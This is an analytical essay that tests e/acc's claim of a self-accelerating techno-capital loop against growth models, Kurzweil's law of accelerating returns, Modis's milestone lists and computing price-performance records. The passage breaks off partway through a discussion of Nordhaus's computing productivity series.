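# Accelerating Returns and Hyperbolic Growth as Evidence for a Self-Improving Techno-Capital Loop

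## The claim and the growth curves needed to test it

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that formed on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible with little regulation, and they expect markets to handle the dangers better than governments would. The name plays on effective altruism, a charitable movement many of whose members worry that AI could cause human extinction, and on accelerationism, a line of thought that owes most to the British philosopher Nick Land. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous account called Beff Jezos introduced e/acc in a May 2022 tweet. In December 2023, Forbes identified the man behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

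E/acc makes the moral claim that growth is good and people should speed it up, and the empirical claim that technology, markets and capital already form a process that feeds on itself and accelerates. Supporters rely heavily on the empirical claim because it lets them present faster growth as where things are heading anyway. Unlike the moral claim, it can be checked, at least partly, against data.

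### What e/acc's founders and allies claim about growth

The pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the founders' version in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy, and that evolution, intelligence and capitalism are later cases of the same tendency. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whichever firms, states and other groups are useful to civilisation as a whole. They write that e/acc means having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and accelerating it towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

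The notes contain no growth rate, equation or date. The word "exponentially" appears, but it describes how much likelier some futures are than others, not how fast anything grows. Beff Jezos and bayeslord warned that they had put the notes together quickly, so it would be unfair to judge the notes as a growth model.

The second text, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), is longer and closer to economics. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and his list of "patron saints" includes Land, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. He takes the term "techno-capital machine" from Land. In his account, specialisation and trade push prices down, lower prices leave buyers with money to spend, the new demand draws in entrepreneurs, and they put more people and machines to work on new goods, which brings prices down again. Andreessen believes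 this has gone on for hundreds of years and "spirals continuously upward". He also wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and drive both to infinity, and he cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological advances increase the rate of further advance.

Call the common core of the two texts the techno-capital loop: technology raises output and profit, which pay for more technology.

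The strength of this claim depends on how one reads a few loose words. "Continuously" cannot be literal, since Fortune (2023) pointed out that Andreessen ignores hundreds of years of market crashes. The charitable reading is that he means an upward trend, but that describes both an economy that grows at a steady 2% forever and one whose growth slows every year without quite stopping. Kurzweil's "the rate of further advance" could mean the amount added each year, which rises even when the percentage rate is constant, or the percentage rate itself, in which case growth has to accelerate. Only the founders' word "singularity" suggests a particular curve, one that reaches infinity at a finite date, but they gloss it as an "asymptotic limit", which could equally describe a ceiling.

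It helps, then, to break the claim into three propositions:

1. The feedback exists. Technology raises output and profit, and some of the gain pays for further technology.
2. The feedback is strong enough to make growth accelerate.
3. The process runs without human direction.

Someone can accept that the feedback exists but doubt that it accelerates anything, or think that growth is accelerating and that people have been steering it throughout.

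"Human direction" can mean at least three things. People may supply the labour and money, they may choose the goals and paths, as when a government decides to build nuclear power stations or a company picks one chip design over another, or they may be able to slow or stop the process. A process can have one of these and lack another. Traders supply a stock exchange's money and effort, and the exchange can halt trading for the day, but nobody chooses where the index goes. In an arms race, every government chooses its own weapons, but none of them may feel able to stop.

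Proponents of the claim disagree about which of these is missing. Land goes furthest. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he describes a "brake failure", in which societies take so long to decide anything that events happen to them, a claim about the ability to stop. Beff Jezos and bayeslord call accurate control of so complex a system "practically impossible", which is mostly about choosing goals and paths. Andreessen hardly accepts the third proposition. He thinks people are the ultimate resource and the masters of technology, and he sees accelerationism as something they do deliberately. Critics sometimes miss this difference. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that e/acc treats progress as inevitable when it is an ongoing human choice. That objection fits Land, and parts of the founders' notes, better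 than it fits Andreessen's manifesto.

### Four shapes of growth

Testing whether growth accelerates means knowing what acceleration would look like, and four curves matter here.

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. The share of households with a telephone has to follow roughly this shape, since it cannot pass 100%.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. The doubling time stays fixed, as it does for money in an account that pays the same interest rate every year. Growth at a steady 0.1% a year is exponential, although in everyday speech the word often just means fast.

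In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. An economy might grow at 3% a year now, 6% in forty years, 12% in eighty and 24% in a hundred and twenty. The economy soon becomes enormous, but it is still finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the thing growing. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called the finite-time singularity.

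In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues gave a good intuition for where hyperbolic growth might come from, which Roodman (2020) retells in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Suppose two populations each grow at 1% a year. If they ignore each other, their total also grows at 1%, so exponential growth needs no interaction between them. If each can copy the other's inventions, the combined population may grow faster than either did alone, in which case the growth rate depends on population size.

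### The growth equation and the time to a singularity

Roodman, who was working for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses von Foerster's equation to study gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year. It has one line:

g = s · y^B

Here y is the size of whatever is growing, g is its growth rate, s is a constant and B is the feedback exponent. The growth rate is proportional to y raised to the power B. If B is 0, g is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If B is 0.5, an economy has to be four times as large to grow at twice the rate.

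The growth rate is the change in y divided by y, so the equation amounts to dy/dt = s · y^(1+B). Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting size y₀ gives the solution for any B other than zero:

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket starts at y₀^(−B) and, when B is above zero, shrinks by the same amount every year. It hits zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (s·B). The exponent outside the bracket is negative, so at that moment y is infinite. Since the current growth rate g₀ equals s · y₀^B, the expression for the date collapses into something much handier:

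time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Nothing else enters. The table works it out for a quantity that is growing at 3% a year now.

| Feedback exponent B | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Growth rate after 30 years | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 5.5% | 67 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 3.3% | 333 |
| 0 | 100% | 3% | never |

With B at 1, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8, the next about 4, and the whole infinite series takes 33 years. The date is also sensitive to the assumed growth rate. At 2%, the series takes 50 years instead of 33.

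Sandberg's (2009) survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. In the equation, any B above zero eventually leads to a singularity, and growth is exponential only if B is exactly zero, a condition economists call a knife-edge. But with a small B, the singularity can take a very long time to arrive. With B at 0.1, growth that starts at 3% a year reaches only 4.3% after a century. The size of B therefore matters as much as its sign.

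Hardly anyone expects growth to actually become infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, treats the singularity as a sign of where the model must break down, much as physicists do. A hyperbola can still describe growth over a real period of history before some limit takes over.

Forethought also found a reason to doubt that feedback loops produce singularities. In the equation, growth feeds back at every instant, but real loops take time to complete. If each turn takes a year, only finitely many turns have happened by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so the total is finite. When every turn adds the square of the current size, the continuous equation gives a hyperbola, but the year-by-year version gives a double exponential. A singularity requires the turns to shorten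 towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

A toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 shows what that would take. In it, AI does all the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next one. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Forethought considers it highly unlikely that real rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short, since making a new generation of chips takes some minimum time. The same ought to hold for an economy, where factories take months or years to build. On this view, a strong feedback loop should normally produce growth that accelerates without becoming infinite, and evidence against a singularity would not be evidence against acceleration.

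### Why short records rarely separate the curves

All four curves start at a size of 1 and a growth rate of 3% a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 20, the hyperbola has a B of 0.5, and the double exponential's growth rate initially rises as fast as the hyperbola's. Their sizes are as follows.

| Years | S-curve | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
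| 20 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| 40 | 3.14 | 3.32 | 5.18 | 6.25 |
| 60 | 5.19 | 6.05 | 18.5 | 100 |
| 67 | 6.03 | 7.39 | 31 | infinite |

After twenty years the S-curve is about 1% below the exponential, and the double exponential is about 1% below the hyperbola. No economic statistic is accurate enough to tell either pair apart, and recessions make it harder still. The gap between the exponential and the hyperbola is wider, at 12%, but one good decade of growth could produce a gap that large too. After sixty years the curves are far enough apart to show which one growth has followed, but that is too late for a forecast to be useful.

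The S-curve is the hardest of the four to identify, because its early part is nearly exponential and the ceiling has almost no effect on the data until growth gets near it. A long run of steady growth is therefore weak evidence that the growth will last. Forethought makes the same point about hyperbolas, which could fit a process very closely until it nears some limit.

Longer records help, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language companion to Roodman's paper, shows the standard way to plot them. Output goes on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same height. With time on an ordinary scale, exponential growth is a straight line and accelerating growth bends upwards. Roodman then puts time on a logarithmic scale too, counting the years that remain until a chosen singularity date, so that 1,000, 100 and 10 years before it are equally far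 apart. On this second graph, a hyperbola is a straight line, but the date has to be chosen before the graph can be drawn. A hyperbola therefore has one more adjustable number than an exponential, and some of its better fit will come from that alone.

Whether growth looks exponential or faster than exponential can depend on the length of the record. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, which is exponential growth, while the growth of gross world product has accelerated significantly over 10,000 years. These facts do not contradict each other, because they describe different quantities.

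The shape of a growth curve also depends on the unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio between two players gives the odds that one beats the other. Forethought observes that the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Unlike dollars of output, most measures of machine intelligence have no agreed zero and no agreed meaning of "twice as much", so the shape of a curve drawn from them may reflect the choice of scale more than the machines' progress.

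### Feedback without acceleration

Even if technology pays for more technology, the growth rate need not rise. A savings account with a fixed interest rate also has feedback, because its interest earns more interest, yet it grows by the same percentage every year.

Feedback can also be too weak to sustain a constant growth rate. If a technology's yearly gain is proportional to the square root of its current level, which corresponds to a B of −0.5, the feedback loop is real because the technology gains more each year as it improves. If it starts at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 3%, it reaches 6.25 after a century, compared with 20 under steady 3% growth. The yearly gain is then two and a half times what it was at the start, but the growth rate has fallen to 1.2%. An engineer could therefore be right that each improvement helps with the next, even though the growth rate declines throughout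 the century.

Evidence that one round of technology helped produce the next is easy to collect, and it supports the existence of the feedback, but it doesn't show whether growth is accelerating. Testing that requires measuring B, or something equivalent, to see whether the percentage growth rate rises as the growing quantity gets larger.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A hyperbola might fit a long record, with B well above zero, even if size did not drive the growth rate. Size has risen with time over most of human history, so anything else that built up over the same centuries, such as a warmer climate or better government, could have raised the growth rate and produced the same curve.

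## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its lists of milestones

The law of accelerating returns that Andreessen cites comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for early text-recognition software and for decades of forecasts about computers. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gives a mechanism, an equation and a figure for how fast progress is speeding up, all of which the e/acc texts lack.

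### Feedback, money and new methods

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He thinks both speed up because each stage supplies better methods for making the next one. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next generation.

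As computing gets cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it. Kurzweil thinks this spending adds a second layer of growth, which makes the total double exponential. He was describing very nearly the techno-capital loop two decades before e/acc.

Kurzweil calls a method a paradigm. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, so it eventually stops improving. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and hold a vacuum. By then transistors had found a niche in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes. Kurzweil expects this to happen each time, because research money moves towards alternatives as a paradigm nears its limit, and he expects the successive S-curves to add up to continuing exponential growth.

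A chain of S-curves doesn't automatically produce exponential growth. Suppose a new paradigm arrives every ten years and each one's ceiling is ten times as high as the last. The total then grows exponentially, by a factor of ten per decade. If each new ceiling is only ten units higher than the last, the total grows in a straight line. If the ceilings keep rising tenfold but the waits between them get longer, growth slows. So the law holds only if new paradigms are big enough and arrive soon enough, and the argument from evolution guarantees neither. Kurzweil's main evidence that they do is the history of computing, where he counts five paradigms since the 1890s.

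Kurzweil also has to explain why the whole chain doesn't hit a limit. Rabbits introduced to Australia multiply until they run out of food and space, but he thinks an evolutionary process has nearly unlimited resources, namely the variety of its surroundings and its own growing "order". In the 2004 statement, he defines order as information that fits a purpose, and notes that a better fit sometimes needs less information, as when one simple theory replaces several. He offers no unit of order, so nobody can check directly whether it grows exponentially. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but he doesn't expect anyone to get near that limit this century.

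Kurzweil's Singularity is a "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", too fast for unaided people to follow, but with finite growth rates. He is therefore claiming double exponential growth, not hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at a finite date.

### The model, line by line

The 2001 essay backs the argument with a small model of computing. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

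V = C1 · W

W = C2 · ∫ V dt

Differentiating the second line gives dW/dt = C2 · V, and substituting the first gives dW/dt = C1 · C2 · W. With k standing for C1 · C2, the solution is

W = W₀ · e^(kt)

This is exponential growth at the rate k. Better computers produce knowledge and knowledge produces better computers, but even with this complete feedback the growth rate stays constant, so the feedback exponent B is exactly zero.

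The growth rate in Kurzweil's model is constant only because computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W). If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, the equation would give a hyperbola, and if it rose with the square root, the growth rate would fall over time. Kurzweil calls proportionality a conservative assumption because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. He may be right, but knowledge has no unit in the model, so we can't measure how computing power depends on it.

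Kurzweil needed acceleration, because by his count the time that computing power per dollar took to double had shrunk from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end. He therefore added N, the money spent on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially at a rate of its own. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N · V. If N grows as e^(bt), then

dW/dt = k · e^(bt) · W

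Dividing both sides by W turns the left-hand side into the growth rate of W, which is k · e^(bt). Integrating from time zero gives

W = W₀ · exp[(k/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential. But the essay prints a different solution:

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the printed formula equals Cb raised to Cc · Cd · t². Because the exponent depends on t squared, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage. For example, if the growth rate goes from 20% to 40% over the first twenty years, the printed formula gives 60% after forty years and 80% after sixty, while a double exponential gives 80% and 160%.

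Kurzweil later fixed this. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets up the differential equation properly and arrives at a double exponential. When Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen criticised his forecasts, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay, and that complaint would be fair about this error. The slip didn't affect the 2001 graph, because the formula Kurzweil fitted to actual computers is a genuine double exponential whose growth rate doubles about every 57 years.

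The more serious problem remains after the correction. The growth rate in the solved equation is k · e^(bt), which depends on the date and not on how much anyone knows. If spending stays flat (b = 0), the acceleration disappears. Kurzweil argues that money flows in because computers have improved, but in the equation the budget grows at a fixed rate whether or not they improve.

Kurzweil's verbal argument can be written as an equation by letting spending rise with computing power, so that N is proportional to V^a for some positive a. Then dW/dt is proportional to W^(1+a), which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to a. His argument therefore leads to hyperbolic growth, which he rejects. He gets growth that stays finite only by assuming that spending rises every year for reasons outside the model.

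That budget can't outgrow the economy forever. Spending that starts at 1% of output and grows ten percentage points a year faster than output would equal all of output in less than fifty years. From then on it could grow only as fast as output, so the model would need economic growth to accelerate too, which is what e/acc wants to use the law to establish.

### A rate of progress that doubles every decade

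Kurzweil applies the law far beyond computers. The earliest technologies, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years to develop. By the year 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 a few years. He estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles about every decade, and concludes from this that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate, compared with about 25 years' worth in the twentieth.

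Kurzweil's arithmetic roughly works. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the twenty-first century contains about 14,800 years of progress at the rate in 2000, and the twentieth contains about 14. Kurzweil adds that the doubling time is itself shrinking, which would raise both figures.

Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years describes only ordinary exponential growth. "Rate" here means the amount of progress per year, and anything that grows at a steady 7.2% a year doubles its yearly gain every decade. His aside that the acceleration is itself accelerating goes further, but he gives no figure for it.

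Some critics read too much into Kurzweil's claim. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he expects the progress of the whole twentieth century to repeat itself in 14 years and then again in 7. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, extends the sequence and finds that it "quickly veers into the absurd". That result depends on assuming that the intervals keep halving, in which case infinitely many of them would fit into 28 years. If the rate of progress doubles each decade, however, the first four intervals are 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep shrinking, but ever more slowly, and their sum grows without limit, so they never converge on a date.

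A larger difficulty is that people don't agree on how to count paradigm shifts. Kurzweil admits in the same Edge piece that their rate is "harder to measure" than the price of computing, though he thinks the trend holds regardless of disputes over details. He relies on charts of milestones to show it.

### How Modis compiled the milestones

The charts in *The Singularity Is Near* run from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet. They plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line.

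Most of the data came from the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis, who later became one of Kurzweil's harshest critics. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected thirteen lists of major events with 302 entries in total. They included a museum's timeline, a list from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar* and 25 milestones from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis left out Boyer's last two entries, human activities devastating the environment and humans disappearing, as futuristic. He then sorted the dates into time intervals that get longer towards the past, looked for clusters, and turned the clusters into 28 "canonical" milestones.

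Sagan's list shows how much a list's format can affect the spacing of its milestones. His calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so a day represents about 40 million years and a second about 475 years. For much of the period between 620 and 40 million years ago, his events are roughly 40 million years apart, and for the last 5,000 years they are roughly 500 years apart. Within each stretch, the spacing matches the calendar's days or seconds and shows no acceleration. Modis also noticed this and suspected that Sagan was filling in his calendar one slot at a time.

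Modis relied almost entirely on his own judgement for the twentieth-century milestones, on which the steepest part of the curve depends. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's reached that far, so Modis added his own, which supplied modern physics around 1900, the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy around 1950, and the Internet in 1995.

Modis (2006) argues in *The Singularity Myth* that Kurzweil then made the evidence look stronger than it was. Two of the lists weren't independent of the others, since Modis had written one and supplied the dates for the other. A third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil also counted Modis's average of the lists as another list, and presented them all as fifteen independent sources.

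### Why such lists come out straight

People remember recent events better than distant ones, and this alone can make milestones appear to accelerate. Suppose important events have always happened at a steady rate, but the chance that a list includes one is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then contain equal numbers of events for each tenfold step back in time, say five between 10 and 100 years ago and five between 100 and 1,000. An event 1,000 years ago will sit about 370 years from the next one, and an event a billion years ago about 370 million years from the next. These points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even though the rate of events never changed.

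The canonical list looks much like this, with each milestone on average about 2.2 times as far in the past as the one after it. Modis's method may also have contributed to this pattern, because the intervals in which he looked for clusters widened in the same logarithmic way.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) raises the same doubt about his own data. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. He concedes that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

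A straight line on these axes also implies that the waits between events shrink to nothing at the present, whenever that is, because each wait is the same fraction of the time before the present. The chart therefore puts a singularity at the date from which time is measured backwards. A similar list made in 1900, with the same bias towards recent events, would have put the singularity in 1900.

Stretching the lists back to the Big Bang is doubtful for another reason. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic evolution slowed over the first few billion years, so a single accelerating curve from the Big Bang onwards combines processes that behaved differently. Even Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, wrote in a comment on Modis's chapter that he had "only intuition and hope" about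 the largest scales.

Change does seem to have accelerated. A Stone Age toolmaker could go a lifetime without seeing a new kind of tool, which hardly anyone could do today. But the lists can't show how much faster change has become or what kind of curve it follows, because they reflect what historians paid attention to as well as what happened.

### Modis's S-curve and what happened to his forecasts

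Modis nonetheless used the same list to argue against Kurzweil. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. Modis then fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and a bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly gain along an S-curve.

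Modis uses "exponential" to mean exponential in a milestone's position in the sequence. In his fit, the gap between milestones shrinks by a factor of about 2.1 each time, so the next milestones arrive after 13.4 years, then 6.3, then 3.0, then 1.4. All the future gaps add up to about 25 years, so growth is hyperbolic in calendar time, with a singularity in the 2020s.

The bell curve fitted better, with a chi-square (the total misfit relative to the error bars) of 20.2 against 28.3 for the exponential, but it also had one more adjustable parameter. The two curves are almost identical until the last gap, between the 1950 cluster and the Internet. That gap is 45 years in Modis's list, about 42 on the bell curve and about 29 on the exponential. The choice between a singularity and a slowdown depends largely on this one gap, and Modis picked the events at both ends of it. He later wrote that the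 uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously.

He put more weight on the forecasts, which in the 2012 chapter looked like this:

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential version failed as a literal forecast, because infinitely many milestones did not arrive in the early 2020s. In an update written two decades after the 2002 article, Modis counted three "cosmic" milestones that the exponential would have delivered by 2018 and said that none had appeared. His verdict is reasonable, but it is a judgement. A supporter could nominate the smartphone, gene editing and the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models), and the method has no independent measure of importance for rejecting them.

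The S-curve hasn't predicted milestones very well either. It put the next one around 2033, but Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already treats AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. If AI's milestone dates from the early 2020s, it came less than thirty years after the Internet, compared with 45 years for the previous gap. By his own scoring, the milestones were still getting closer together well after the slowdown should have begun.

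Modis's date for the peak has also moved. In 2002 he placed the fastest change around 1990. When he applied the method to another author's list of thirteen events, he got a peak around 1860, which he called exceptionally good agreement. The 2025 paper puts the maximum "around our times", and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still expects that the rise may soon begin to slow. His peak stays close to the present, much as the singularity does on Kurzweil's chart. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, a separate study, notes that the milestone data can be read either as the first half of an S-curve or as a run-up to a singularity.

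Modis has a more general argument, which doesn't depend on the milestones. He thinks every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, and he tries to estimate how much growth is left. Kurzweil had written of a "knee" where an exponential becomes explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, because it grows at the same percentage rate throughout and the apparent bend moves when you rescale the graph. He still uses the term, for the moment when growth starts to matter to society. In the examples he examined in 2012 (American oil production, transistors per chip and world population), he chose where to put each knee himself, and they came at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, which would leave at most about fourteenfold growth to come.

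Ceilings are also hard to predict while growth continues. In the 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that the Internet rush was over for the time being. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33%, with a lull of about a decade before any new wave. But the share kept climbing, and well over half of the world's population is now online. Modis is surely right that growth has limits, but a limit estimated from a fitted S-curve can be off by decades or by many multiples.

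### What Kurzweil defends now

Kurzweil replied in the same volume as Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He protested that he had made the point about S-curves himself, and that Modis kept confusing single paradigms, such as shrinking transistors, with the longer trend that runs through all of them. Modis's chapter had already argued that a series of S-curves is itself bounded by a larger S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computing, but calculates that there is room for a further improvement of trillions of times, about as much as computing had already achieved. The two men agree that the curve eventually bends but disagree about how far away the bend is, which the milestones can't settle.

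Kurzweil's reply also narrowed the law. In 2001 he had applied it to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", but in 2012 he described it as a claim that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially across successive paradigms. He dismissed Modis's examples of gross domestic product (GDP), population and nuclear power as having "nothing to do with my thesis". Yet *The Singularity Is Near* contains a chart of American GDP with an exponential trend, which Modis had set out to refute. The narrowing matters for e/acc because output and profit are part of the techno-capital loop. If GDP lies outside the law, even a perfect record for computers would establish only one part of the loop.

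Kurzweil kept to this narrower version in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which again presents the law as one about information technologies. He also stands by his old forecast that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

Kurzweil can answer the charge of picking his evidence much better for computers than for his lists of milestones. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier once asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from around 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This is a strong reply because anyone can look up the price and speed of each machine, whereas milestones such as the domestication of fire have no comparable measurements.

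## Price and performance records of single technologies

The best-known record of this kind is Moore's law. People quote it in several versions, and Gordon Moore himself proposed only some of them.

### What Moore observed

In 1965 Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote about manufacturing costs. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so each extra component lowered the cost per component. Past a certain number, though, too many chips had faults and the cost per component rose again. In any given year, therefore, some number of components gave the lowest cost per component. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history from 2002, reports that Moore put this number at about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore concluded that it had doubled every year since 1959 and projected that it would reach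 65,000 by 1975. His chart had five points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. He attributed a factor of 640 in the growth so far to chips becoming about 20 times larger and components about 32 times denser. He credited the remaining factor of 100, needed to reach the 64,000 components he claimed, to "circuit and device cleverness", which he thought was nearly exhausted. Tuomi objects that Moore had quietly switched from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones, and doubts that a chip with 64,000 components existed at the time.

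The popular figure of 18 months matches neither of Moore's forecasts. Moore later said, "I never said 18 months." He thought an Intel colleague got that figure by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds.

The two-year version of Moore's law held up well on average. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives the continuously compounded growth rate as 34% a year, which equals an annual increase of about 40%, or a doubling roughly every two years.

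Growth in transistor counts was much less regular than the average. Tuomi fitted trends to all of Intel's processors and found that the counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip, and about every 54 months across the early Pentium families. The counts then jumped, partly because Intel started putting memory on the same chip as the processor. In 1998 this change took one Celeron model from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months.

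A trend also depends on which date is assigned to each chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983. Anyone drawing a trend can choose either date, and Tuomi points out that straight lines are easy to get if the points can be moved along the time axis.

### Kurzweil's equation and his forecast for 2023

Kurzweil thought that transistor counts were the wrong thing to track. He preferred calculations per second per $1,000, which captures improvements in design as well as in the size of components, and which can be measured for machines that have no transistors at all. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century and fitted this equation:

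calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours or so. In 2000 it is 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. Differentiating the exponent gives the doubling time:

doubling time = 4.1 years ÷ 3.4^((year − 1900)/100)

This is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

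Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2×10^16 calculations per second around 2023. This was his estimate of the human brain's computing power, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The fitted curve reaches that level in late 2023. It also reproduces his other dates, including 2049 for the combined computing power of all human brains, so the forecasts are only extrapolations of the curve.

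Kurzweil's own later figures fall far short of his 2001 forecasts. The chart in his 2024 book ends with Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip that customers rent, at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. At that rate $1,000 buys 1.3×10^14 calculations per second, about a hundredth of the forecast after allowing for inflation. The comparison is generous to him, since the TPU performs the simple neural-network calculations that the forecasts assumed, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones.

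The equation's forecast was about a hundred times too high, but it was only about six years early, since the equation passed the TPU's level around 2017. The miss is more damaging to the claim of acceleration. If price-performance had started at the equation's value for 2000 and kept doubling every 1.2 years, the equation's rate at that time, it would have ended up several times higher than it did. Measured from the same starting value, the doubling time since 2000 has averaged about 1.4 years, which is very fast growth but slower than the equation's initial rate.

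A 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, is less favourable. It put the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at about 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch compared chips at a fixed numerical precision, whereas Kurzweil's chart also benefits from the shift to lower-precision arithmetic. Chip designers deserve some credit for that shift, but precision can't keep falling for long, because each number needs at least one bit.

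An earlier forecast failed in a similar way. In 2001 Kurzweil expected IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer to reach a million billion calculations per second by 2005. The largest machine in late 2006, a Blue Gene, reached a little over a quarter of that.

### One accelerating curve or a break around 1945

In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus built a separate, larger series, starting with data that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had collected. He found that the cost of computing had barely changed before 1940, and that performance improved by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

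The final version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), covers 253 devices. It measures performance relative to a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in eighty. For later machines, Nordhaus used standard benchmarks and linked the measures into a single index. As a check, a colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. In this test, the computer ran at 470 billion times the speed of manual calculation. The chained index gave 410 billion, so the chaining had introduced little drift.

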